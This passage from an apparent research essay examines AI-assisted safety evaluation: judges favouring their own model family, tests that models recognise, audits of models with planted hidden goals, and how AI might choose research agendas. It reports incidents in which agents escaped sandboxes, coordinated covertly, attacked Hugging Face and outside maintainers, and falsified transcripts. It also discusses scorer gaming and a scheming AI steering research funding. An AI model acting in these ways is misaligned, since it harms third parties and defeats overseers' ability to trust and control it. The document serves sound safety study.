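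The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent of the available support, 7.6 points more than the 54.4 percent they got from the other three judges. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with the average of 46.0 percent it gave other families suggests a larger bias of 16 points, but that comparison ignores the other judges' high ratings of Qwen's answers. The Yi judge seemed to have no bias when its support for its own family was compared with its support for others, but it also gave its own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Across the four families, this extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it didn't shrink when the researchers allowed for human opinions of the answers.

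Hiding the author's name would probably not remove this bias. Text from a judge's own model family was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge per token as text from another family. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the bias.

A model can favour its own answers even when the grading criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passed a test. As a judge of code, GPT-5 was right 97 percent of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. The bias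 was stronger for criteria that describe something the answer should not do, which is a particular concern for safety graders because they mostly look for bad behaviour.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to score their own families higher after allowing for quality, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of ten when told that Claude had written a transcript. The small effect of the label is reassuring, but a judge could still prefer unlabelled text written in a familiar style.

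How much this bias matters depends on how people use the score. A judge that misses 10 percent of other models' failures and 15 percent of its own family's could reverse the order of two similar models on a leaderboard, but a developer deciding on a release would rarely miss a common fault because of it. A judge that misses every example of one rare fault is more dangerous, even if its average bias is tiny.

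### Tests that the target recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some clues are inherent in the test's purpose, since a scenario about misuse of power has to give the model some power. Others are avoidable, such as implausible user messages, inconsistent tool results or obvious bait. In Petri 2.0, a separate model checks the auditor's messages before the target sees them and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 percent.

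This figure counts only cases where the model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes a passage from the Opus 4.6 card saying that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. If a target model mentions tests less often, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may just have stopped mentioning its suspicions.

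Greater realism also had a drawback. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the revised tests, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had apparently missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now buried in mundane detail. A model can therefore score well because it behaved well, recognised the test or overlooked the opportunity, and the score alone does not show which.

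Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on built with the AI Security Institute's red team, runs the target model inside real coding-agent software, with the software's usual instructions and tools. This removes one source of clues that the model is being tested, but the auditor still plays the user, and its messages can reveal the test.

A builder can also leak the test by accident, as with the file named "scheming_test.py". A search for words such as "test" and "scheming" would catch that file before the target saw it. Bowkis and colleagues point to a leak that is harder to find. Models can identify a text's author from subtle clues, so a scenario's style might reveal that it is a test, and a human reviewer would not think to check for that. The risk is probably greatest when the builder and the target are the same model.

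### Flaws that later work inherits

A mistake in an evaluation can affect every project that uses it. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and reports that the AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. The agents in the August study also worked directly to improve a Petri score.

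Suppose Petri's judge mistook a fluent apology for honesty. Developers would train models to apologise fluently, the models' scores would rise, and an outside evaluator using the same judge would confirm the improvement. Agents that search hard for a higher score are especially likely to find such a flaw. Pombal and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which models that judge their own training learn to satisfy their own preferences without improving at the task.

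Such flaws can also last a long time. The detailed criticism of the 2022 questions appeared more than 18 months after Anthropic published them. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* estimated that, by then, 45 percent of the AI safety benchmarks in one public database contained model-written material. In the terms used at the start, k was over a year, and ρ rose with every new project that relied on the questions.

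### Why developers delegate the work anyway

Evaluations written by hand have serious problems too. Anthropic notes that they take a long time to develop, can leak into the training data of later models, and become too easy. Even a well-designed test is not much use if it is finished after the model's release or if the model was trained on it. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in one set of hacking challenges when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress.

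Bloom's first benchmarks show how much faster delegation can be. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. The benchmarks took only a few days to design and generate. One person spending five minutes on each conversation would need 1,600 hours just to read them.

Using several models to build an evaluation can also add variety. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to write questions that test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant. Either set alone would be a poor test, but together they cover more. A team can also generate fresh scenarios for each new model, which makes memorised answers less useful but makes scores from different versions harder to compare.

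### Anchors, planted faults and outside builders

Human-written anchor items can restore some of that comparability. A team might write 50 scenarios, keep them private and give them to every model alongside the generated test. If a new model does much better on the generated scenarios but no better on the anchors, the test has probably become easier. If the gap is as large as Haiku's 25 and 88 percent, the team should reread both sets. The anchors will contain human mistakes, so the team shouldn't simply adjust the generated test until the two agree.

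Researchers can also try an evaluation on models with known faults, as Gupta and colleagues did. If it misses a planted fault, it is not ready. For a larger collection of models, teams can use AuditBench, a set of 56 with hidden behaviours that Anthropic has released. Passing this kind of test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a fault that someone planted with an instruction may be more obvious and consistent than one that arises in training. A simpler check is to tell a model to answer each question as safely as it can, then as dangerously as it can. If the score hardly changes between the two, the questions are probably unclear or provoke refusals, and the evaluation could not reveal a dangerous model.

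A developer can reduce shared blind spots and family bias by using another company's models to write scenarios and grade replies. Petri 2.0's tests used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three. Pombal and colleagues found that, in instruction-following tests, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including good judges helped more than including diverse ones. Models from different companies may also have learned from similar data or from one another's outputs, so people still need to read a sample of transcripts, especially those the judges disagree on.

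The scoring code needs separate protection. A team can keep a set of transcripts with known scores and rescore them after every change to the code, which would expose many bad repairs in minutes. In the invented case of the 30 timeouts, this check would catch the bad repair only if the saved set included a timeout. A person should also read every change that can alter a score, and the model under test should not be able to edit the code between that review and the final run.

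A faulty evaluation is easy to fix before anyone relies on it, since the team can correct the grader and rescore the saved transcripts. Once a developer has trained or released a model based on the result, the fix may require retraining the model, and it cannot undo harm to users. People can readily check whether a test ran correctly and whether its grader agrees with them on sample transcripts, but they find it much harder to tell whether the scenarios cover the fault that matters or whether the tested model behaved naturally.

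Writing scenarios requires little more than a description of the behaviour, but running them requires the model itself. Tests of dangerous abilities may also require real tools. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

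Developers can already have AI write scenarios, run routine tests and draft graders, as long as they test the results on planted faults and on transcripts scored by people. People should still choose what to measure, set the pass mark before seeing the score and approve every change to the scoring code. No model should give final approval for repairs to a test that it must pass.

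## Red-teaming and auditing other models

An evaluation measures a behaviour that someone has already decided to test, so developers have to search for faults that nobody has thought to test for. In red-teaming, they look for inputs that make a model misbehave, such as an ordinary question that draws an insult. In auditing, they look for a hidden fault in the model itself, such as a goal it picked up in training and does not reveal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate.

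Much of red-teaming and auditing consists of talking to the model, and an AI agent can hold hundreds of conversations at once. Agents also make it possible to measure how well auditing works, because developers can repeat the same test audit with fresh copies of an agent. Human auditors can do each test audit only once, since afterwards they know the answer.

### When an auditor finds nothing

An agent's report of a failure is easier to check than its report that it found none. If an agent reports that a model lies about deleted files, a researcher can replay the conversation 20 times and count the lies. This works even if the agent is careless or dishonest, as long as the replays use the real model. A report of no failures gives the researcher nothing to replay. The model may be sound, or the agent may have looked in the wrong places, given up early or withheld what it found.

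Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault. Its auditor finds such faults 40 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the fault. The auditor would catch 40 of them and report nothing on the other 60, or on the 900 sound models. A model that gets a clean report therefore still has a 60 in 960 chance of being faulty, or 6.25 percent. In general, if p is the prior suspicion and d the detection rate, the suspicion that remains is

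p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

To bring it below 1 percent with one audit, the auditor would have to find 91 percent of faults.

How much repeating the audit helps depends on why the auditor misses problems. The table gives the remaining suspicion, in percent, under three assumptions that each produce a 40 percent detection rate on a single run.

| Runs, all finding nothing | Every run has a fresh 40% chance | Half of faults found 80% of the time, half never | The same 40% of faults found every time |
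|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Ten clean reports from the same auditor are nearly conclusive if its misses are random, but an auditor with a blind spot will miss the same problem each time, so the last nine reports add little or nothing.

### Detection rates on planted faults

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built in 2025 and tested on models with faults its researchers had planted. One agent, the investigator, played the hidden-goal game that human teams had played, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data. It found the goal in 13 percent of runs. Its main weakness was fixing on an early idea and no longer considering others. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success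 rate rose to 42 percent. Four independent tries at 13 percent would do about as well, so the runs' failures were probably correlated, although the combining agent may also have discarded some correct answers.

Another agent wrote behavioural tests on request, and 88 percent of the time its tests distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent, which was not told what to look for, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

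These numbers come with a caution, since the researchers developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it.

A larger trial followed in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, for 56 models in total. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each target 16 times and ended each run with up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

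With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most effective added tool used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. With access to summaries of Petri conversations, the agent did slightly worse than with chat alone, succeeding in 30.9 percent of runs.

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. If an auditor thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model had one of these behaviours, a single run that didn't find it would lower that to 0.7 percent for the animal-welfare behaviour, but only to 7.5 percent for deference. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the deference in 41 runs and the animal-welfare behaviour in 37, so each set-up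 was better at finding a different behaviour.

With some methods, the agent never found certain faults, however often it tried. In one model trained to oppose AI regulation, the chat-only agent never found the behaviour, while an agent with an activation oracle found it 88 percent of the time. Another model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally, so an auditor who didn't mention working at Anthropic could talk to it for a long time without finding anything.

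The 58 percent is also an average over easy and hard targets. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Its advantage over plain chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing. A developer worried about scheming cares most about models that conceal things well, so it should not rely on the overall average. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the success rate does not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

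*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent, and they had not been trained to avoid detection.

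Developers already have to interpret audits that find nothing wrong with real models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants, and confirmed no instance of it. Two Claude models often refused some of the work, and a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. The result lowers suspicion of these models, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how often the test would catch comparable models that do sabotage research.

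Repeated audits are more useful when they differ. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives, so a team can vary the auditor's tools, underlying model and instructions.

### Failures of character that nobody planted

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories of ordinary questions that led seven models to violate principles about their character. They took 12 principles from the document Anthropic uses to describe Claude's character, such as that the assistant should not be sexist. Their search differs from red-teaming that
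finds a peculiar string of text that breaks a model but that no user would type, which is a common result.

One language model proposes a category, and another writes realistic questions that belong to it. The target answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates the principle. The search then moves towards categories with high average scores. Without a filter, many of the results looked like deliberate attempts to break the model, so a filter can be added to exclude questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

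The search turned up failures that few people would have thought to test for. When users asked for a long-range forecast of technology, Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity, especially when the question was in Chinese and asked for a list. When asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described memories of a childhood in China as its own.

Both of the study's search methods beat random sampling in every comparison, with a budget of 102,400 questions per search. For Llama, the best category found by search on the principle against AI supremacy scored 11.7, compared with 2.9 for the best found by random sampling. The scores have no natural unit and are not detection rates. The faults were not planted, so nobody knows how many the search missed.

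A category is still a more useful finding than a single bad prompt. Suppose one question in 100,000 falls into the category and the model answers half of them badly. A fixed test of 10,000 random questions has about a 10 percent chance of including one, but a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give 500 bad answers. A person can check the finding by writing a few new questions that fit the description, which also shows whether the scoring model was right to mark the answers as bad.

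### The break-in at Hugging Face

Auditors and red-teamers may need powerful tools and models without their usual safeguards. Two incidents in July 2026 show what can go wrong with that kind of access, although the agents in both were taking hacking tests rather than doing alignment research.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared internal server. Some found a way to leave messages for one another through that server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the exercises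 were scored.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later became administrators of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which it does not name. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they were guarding against a check that OpenAI's scorer did not contain.

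Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI had also run the agents without the safeguards it gives customers. In a later test, its standard instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training in late May, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not realise what this meant. They rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and by 8 July an agent had started another. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the early signs. The company had AI monitors that read models' reasoning and actions but was not running them on these evaluations.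 It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts to audit and had to rely heavily on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. This makes the asymmetry less reassuring, because a researcher can confirm a past failure only if the agent could not alter the record of it.

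OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then restoring them one at a time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, for two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

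The company now requires stronger isolation. It also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they should pause the work. Safety and alignment projects have priority in moving to the new environments.

### Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet

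The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

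In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, because the internet access they already had was enough.

Some prompts contained mistakes that made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so these mistakes only partly explain the misbehavior. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. General security monitoring caught the activity after about three days, and staff stopped every run within an hour of that.

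The institute is now adding live monitoring and finer control over network connections, and checking that tasks have a permitted solution. It also requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation. Anthropic responded in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely.

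Anthropic had found four other incidents in evaluations from a single partner. In those evaluations, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its old transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Checking that a search finds the known cases is a sensible test of the method, but a search that misses half of all such incidents could still find these four.

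### Access for research agents

Neither incident shows how often research agents would do the same, and ordinary safeguards would probably make it much rarer. But automated auditing can easily recreate the conditions, since it involves long runs, many copies and hard goals. When the audited model is sound, the auditor's task is impossible because there is no fault to find. If developers reward only discoveries, the auditor then has a reason to invent a fault or look for the answer key. Auditors need to be able to report finding nothing without penalty, and developers should check such reports by including models with known faults among those audited.

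Most auditing does not require the access that caused the trouble. The most successful tools in AuditBench needed only text from the target. A separate program can relay messages between the auditor and the target, so the auditor can stay offline and needs no access to the weights. The program can also run interpretability tools for the auditor, as it can for labelling agents. It can simulate the target's tools too, which is less realistic but prevents an attack from reaching a third party's server.

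Keeping parallel auditors apart prevents them from working together to get around a restriction, and makes them less likely to adopt one another's early ideas and miss the same faults. A separate system should keep their transcripts where no agent can edit them.

Tests of hacking ability are harder to confine because they may need a realistic target. An agent that runs them for researchers would itself be a dangerous model, and it would control another one. People should approve each connection to the outside world, watch the run live, and have the authority to stop it.

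When an agent reports a failure, the finding is easy to check. A clean report is hard to check, and its value depends on how often the agent detects similar, well-hidden faults. Mistakes also differ in how reversible they are. A false alarm takes only a few hours to review, but a missed fault can reach every user before anyone discovers it, and the developer cannot undo an attack on an outside organisation. The work can require anything from a text channel to access to live networks and models without safeguards.

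Developers can therefore let AI agents search other models for failures now, provided the agents work through a text channel and people replay every serious finding. They should not let an agent decide that a model has no hidden faults, or give an agent open internet access just because it is doing safety research.

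## Choosing what to research

Before an agent can audit a model for hidden goals, someone has to decide that hidden goals are worth looking for. Researchers call the judgement behind such choices research taste. People often use "agenda setting" to refer to three different choices: which experiment to run next, which method to try on a given problem, and which problems a field should work on.

Choices of experiment, method and problem differ mainly in how soon anyone learns that they were wrong. A poor experiment usually produces a poor score within hours. A poor method may take up months of work before anyone notices, and a field can pursue the wrong problem for years. A bad agenda also does more harm per day than a bad experiment, because it occupies everyone who follows it rather than one graphics processor.

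### The next experiment

AI already makes the quickest of these choices better than experts do, at least on problems with a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight machine-learning tasks, including choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. To keep programming skill from affecting the results, they had the model under test describe each experiment and interpret the outcome, while a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

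Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

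By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

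The benchmark doesn't test the choice of problem, since every task comes with one. It also supplies a reliable score, which alignment researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With four tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the harder version, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen.

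Two other results suggest where people still contribute. The best experts measured the random variation between runs at the start and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An AI reviewer also checked 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature and found no truly new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either, so these tasks may simply reward skilful recombination of existing ideas.

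Some agents already use a model to choose which experiments get computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), agents guided this way took about 15 hours to match what unguided agents achieved in 24. A bad choice wastes one experiment and shows up in the next score.

### The method for a given problem

Judging a method takes longer, because someone has to carry it out. An earlier study found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas above human ones. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the advantage lasted. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers; 24 of the ideas came from an AI agent and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores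 out of ten.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They finished below the human ideas, though with 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence of how good today's models' ideas are. The finding that expert review of proposals is unreliable is more likely to hold. Experts reading the proposals preferred the AI ideas, which later did no better than the human ones and possibly worse, and on most measures a proposal's score only weakly predicted the finished project's score. A developer who relies on experts to read and approve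 AI-proposed methods would be using the same unreliable check.

Later comparisons are larger, but most stop before anyone carries out the ideas. *IdeaTaste* gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. By one measure, the proposals matched human papers 18 percent as often as human papers matched each other. They matched on the problem far more often than on the method. In one case, an agent and human researchers both aimed to reduce the delay when a model loads its specialised parts. The researchers retrained the model to reuse recent parts, while the agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need.

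An agent's proposal that matches no human paper might be a good idea that everyone else missed. To find out, the study had eleven reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On expected success, unmatched AI proposals scored 26 points out of 100 lower than unmatched human papers, while the gap for matched pairs was 15 points. This suggests that most of the unmatched AI proposals were weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. But the reviewers correctly labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores, and Si and colleagues found this kind of forecast unreliable. The six models tested also did not include the strongest available.

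*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar pattern in economics, where AI-written papers fell short of human ones by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and 0.90 on execution. Training can help when there are past results to learn from. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained this way predicted which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark more accurately than much larger models without this training. A good starting idea may matter less when an agent gets quick feedback. In Anthropic's August study, human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage.

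### Judging alignment proposals

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored 135 alignment research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher at first agreed only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

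For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher out of five. Researchers agreed with the chosen answers 77 percent of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The model did worse partly because it favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it reached 69 percent. The researchers have a real lead, but only in fairly clear cases. The ordinary pairs provided hardly any human standard against which to judge a model.

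In recordings of the discussions, 17 percent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23 percent, the researchers made different predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and only results can settle those. In a further 21 percent, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of finishing differently, and results may not settle those disagreements.

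In December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose two of 40 research proposals written by an AI system and entered them, unlabelled, alongside human proposals in the selection for Anthropic's research fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that either was AI-written. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but the better one's ranking suggests that AI can already produce ordinary proposals if people choose which ones to use.

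### Which problems a field should work on

No published test seems to measure whether AI can decide well which problems a whole field should work on. In the nearest tests, agents predict what researchers will study next. *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if particular topics will gain or lose share within 54 areas of AI research. With a search tool, GPT-6 Sol correctly identified 73 percent of recent changes but only 53 percent of those in the following six months, where guessing would get 50 percent.

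In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose up to five ideas for each of 52 topics at various dates, then checked those ideas against later papers. The model family that did best also made broader forecasts, which are easier to match to a later paper, and the researchers could not tell how much this helped.

Even a perfect forecast of what people will study would not show what they should study. Testing directly whether an agenda was the right choice would require comparing its results with what the same researchers would have achieved under another agenda, which is impossible because nobody can rerun a decade of research.

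Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task. It requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough. Checking individual papers doesn't settle either question. Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether as an example of a mistaken belief that physicists widely shared. A reviewer in 1880 could have verified every calculation in a paper on the aether and still approved a programme built on something that does not exist. Michelson and Morley's experiment cast doubt on the aether in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity followed in 1905. Hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

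### The argument for delegating it last

The usual argument for handing agenda setting to AI last is that errors take a long time to show, they redirect all later work, and nobody sees the research that was not done.

The first premise holds for choosing a field's problems but not for choosing the next experiment, so it cannot justify reserving every kind of choice for humans. It also matters more when time is short. If a lab puts 30 researchers on a problem for 18 months and then finds that solving it would make no model safer, it has lost 45 researcher-years of work. If more capable models arrived in the meantime, it has also missed the chance to do the right research before they arrived. Small pilot projects can reveal sooner that a method fails, but they rarely show that a problem is unimportant.

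A large trial shows how far the second premise holds. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a system of about ten thousand AI agents organised into laboratories that compete for computing time. The human in charge asked only for better ways to pretrain language models. The first labs proposed building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from nothing, and most later work followed them because the human wrote each new call for proposals in response to the labs' papers. An early choice therefore redirected later work, even though the agents who made it had no formal say over what came next.

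A lab that had taken no part in the early work nevertheless questioned whether the method was still better after counting the computing used to train the smaller model. The lab received funding to rebuild the experiment and reported that the method still reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree. How much an agenda redirects later work therefore depends on whether anyone can get money to question it, and it redirects all later work only if it controls the whole budget.

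The hardest problem to address is research that never gets done. Others can rerun a flawed experiment, but a study that nobody funded leaves no data to check. A scheming AI could exploit this without falsifying anything, by steering funding away from the research most likely to expose it, even if every project it approved was excellent.

Two practices can reveal some of the research that goes undone, though not problems that nobody has thought of. In Research City, an agent that declines to propose anything must write down its argument against doing the work, and the system keeps it. Asaria and colleagues also suggest a lottery among proposals close to the funding line. A funder could go further and support the best 20 of 100 proposals, plus five drawn at random from the rest. If the random five did as well as the top 20 over several rounds, the ranking would be adding little.

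### Human agendas and the value of variety

All three premises apply to people as well as to AI. Physicists once believed in the aether, and safety researchers could barely agree on which proposals were better. Showing that people should keep choosing what to research requires a further premise, that AI would choose worse or that its mistakes would be harder to correct.

There is moderate evidence that AI would choose methods worse than human researchers do, but no evidence that it would choose worse among whole fields. The case that its mistakes would be harder to correct is stronger. Human researchers' disagreement made *TASTE* difficult to build, but it also gives a field some protection, because one funder often supports what another rejects. If every laboratory asked the same model for its agenda, they would all leave out the same things.

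Variety may matter more than taste. If 20 projects each have a 5 percent chance of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If all 20 are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is 5 percent. A funder with better taste who doubled each project's chance to 10 percent, but still backed 20 versions of one idea, would have only a 10 percent chance of any success.

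AI can write thousands of research proposals, but so far it has mostly produced similar ones. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields with instructions that asked for novelty. The ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers from the same areas, and stayed closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that between 47 and 64 percent of AI ideas, depending on the model, set out to connect separate lines of existing work, compared with 12 percent of human papers. Some of the gap may come from comparing raw ideas with published papers, which reviewers have already selected partly for novelty.

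People can correct much of this by handing out different topics. In *IdeaTaste*, one model's proposals on machine-learning systems scored 49 percent for diversity of ideas when each agent chose freely and 83 percent when each received a topic, compared with 85 percent for human papers. Vague and varied suggestions helped Anthropic's April agents in much the same way. The topics in *IdeaTaste* came from the existing literature, though, so they spread agents across known problems. The case for variety therefore supports using AI to fill out a broad agenda, but not letting a single model set the agenda.

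### Advice and authority

A proposed agenda does no harm if people refuse it, which is a good reason to let AI propose freely. But deciding what to refuse takes time and the same judgement as deciding what to research. One small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals, and a person spending half an hour on each would need about 50 hours to read them. Having an AI pick the best ten would save most of that time, but it would also give the AI much of the authority over what gets researched, because people would never consider the other ninety.

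Research City goes further and lets AI judges award the computing time. One judge scores the method, another the value of the result and a third the boldness of the idea, and the highest-ranked proposals get grants. The agents submitted about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants, and no human acted between the opening of each call for proposals and the first reports. The human controls the calls, the invitations, the judges' instructions and the total budget, but assigns no tasks. Such arrangements are still unusual, and planning is only a small share of what OpenAI's agents do.

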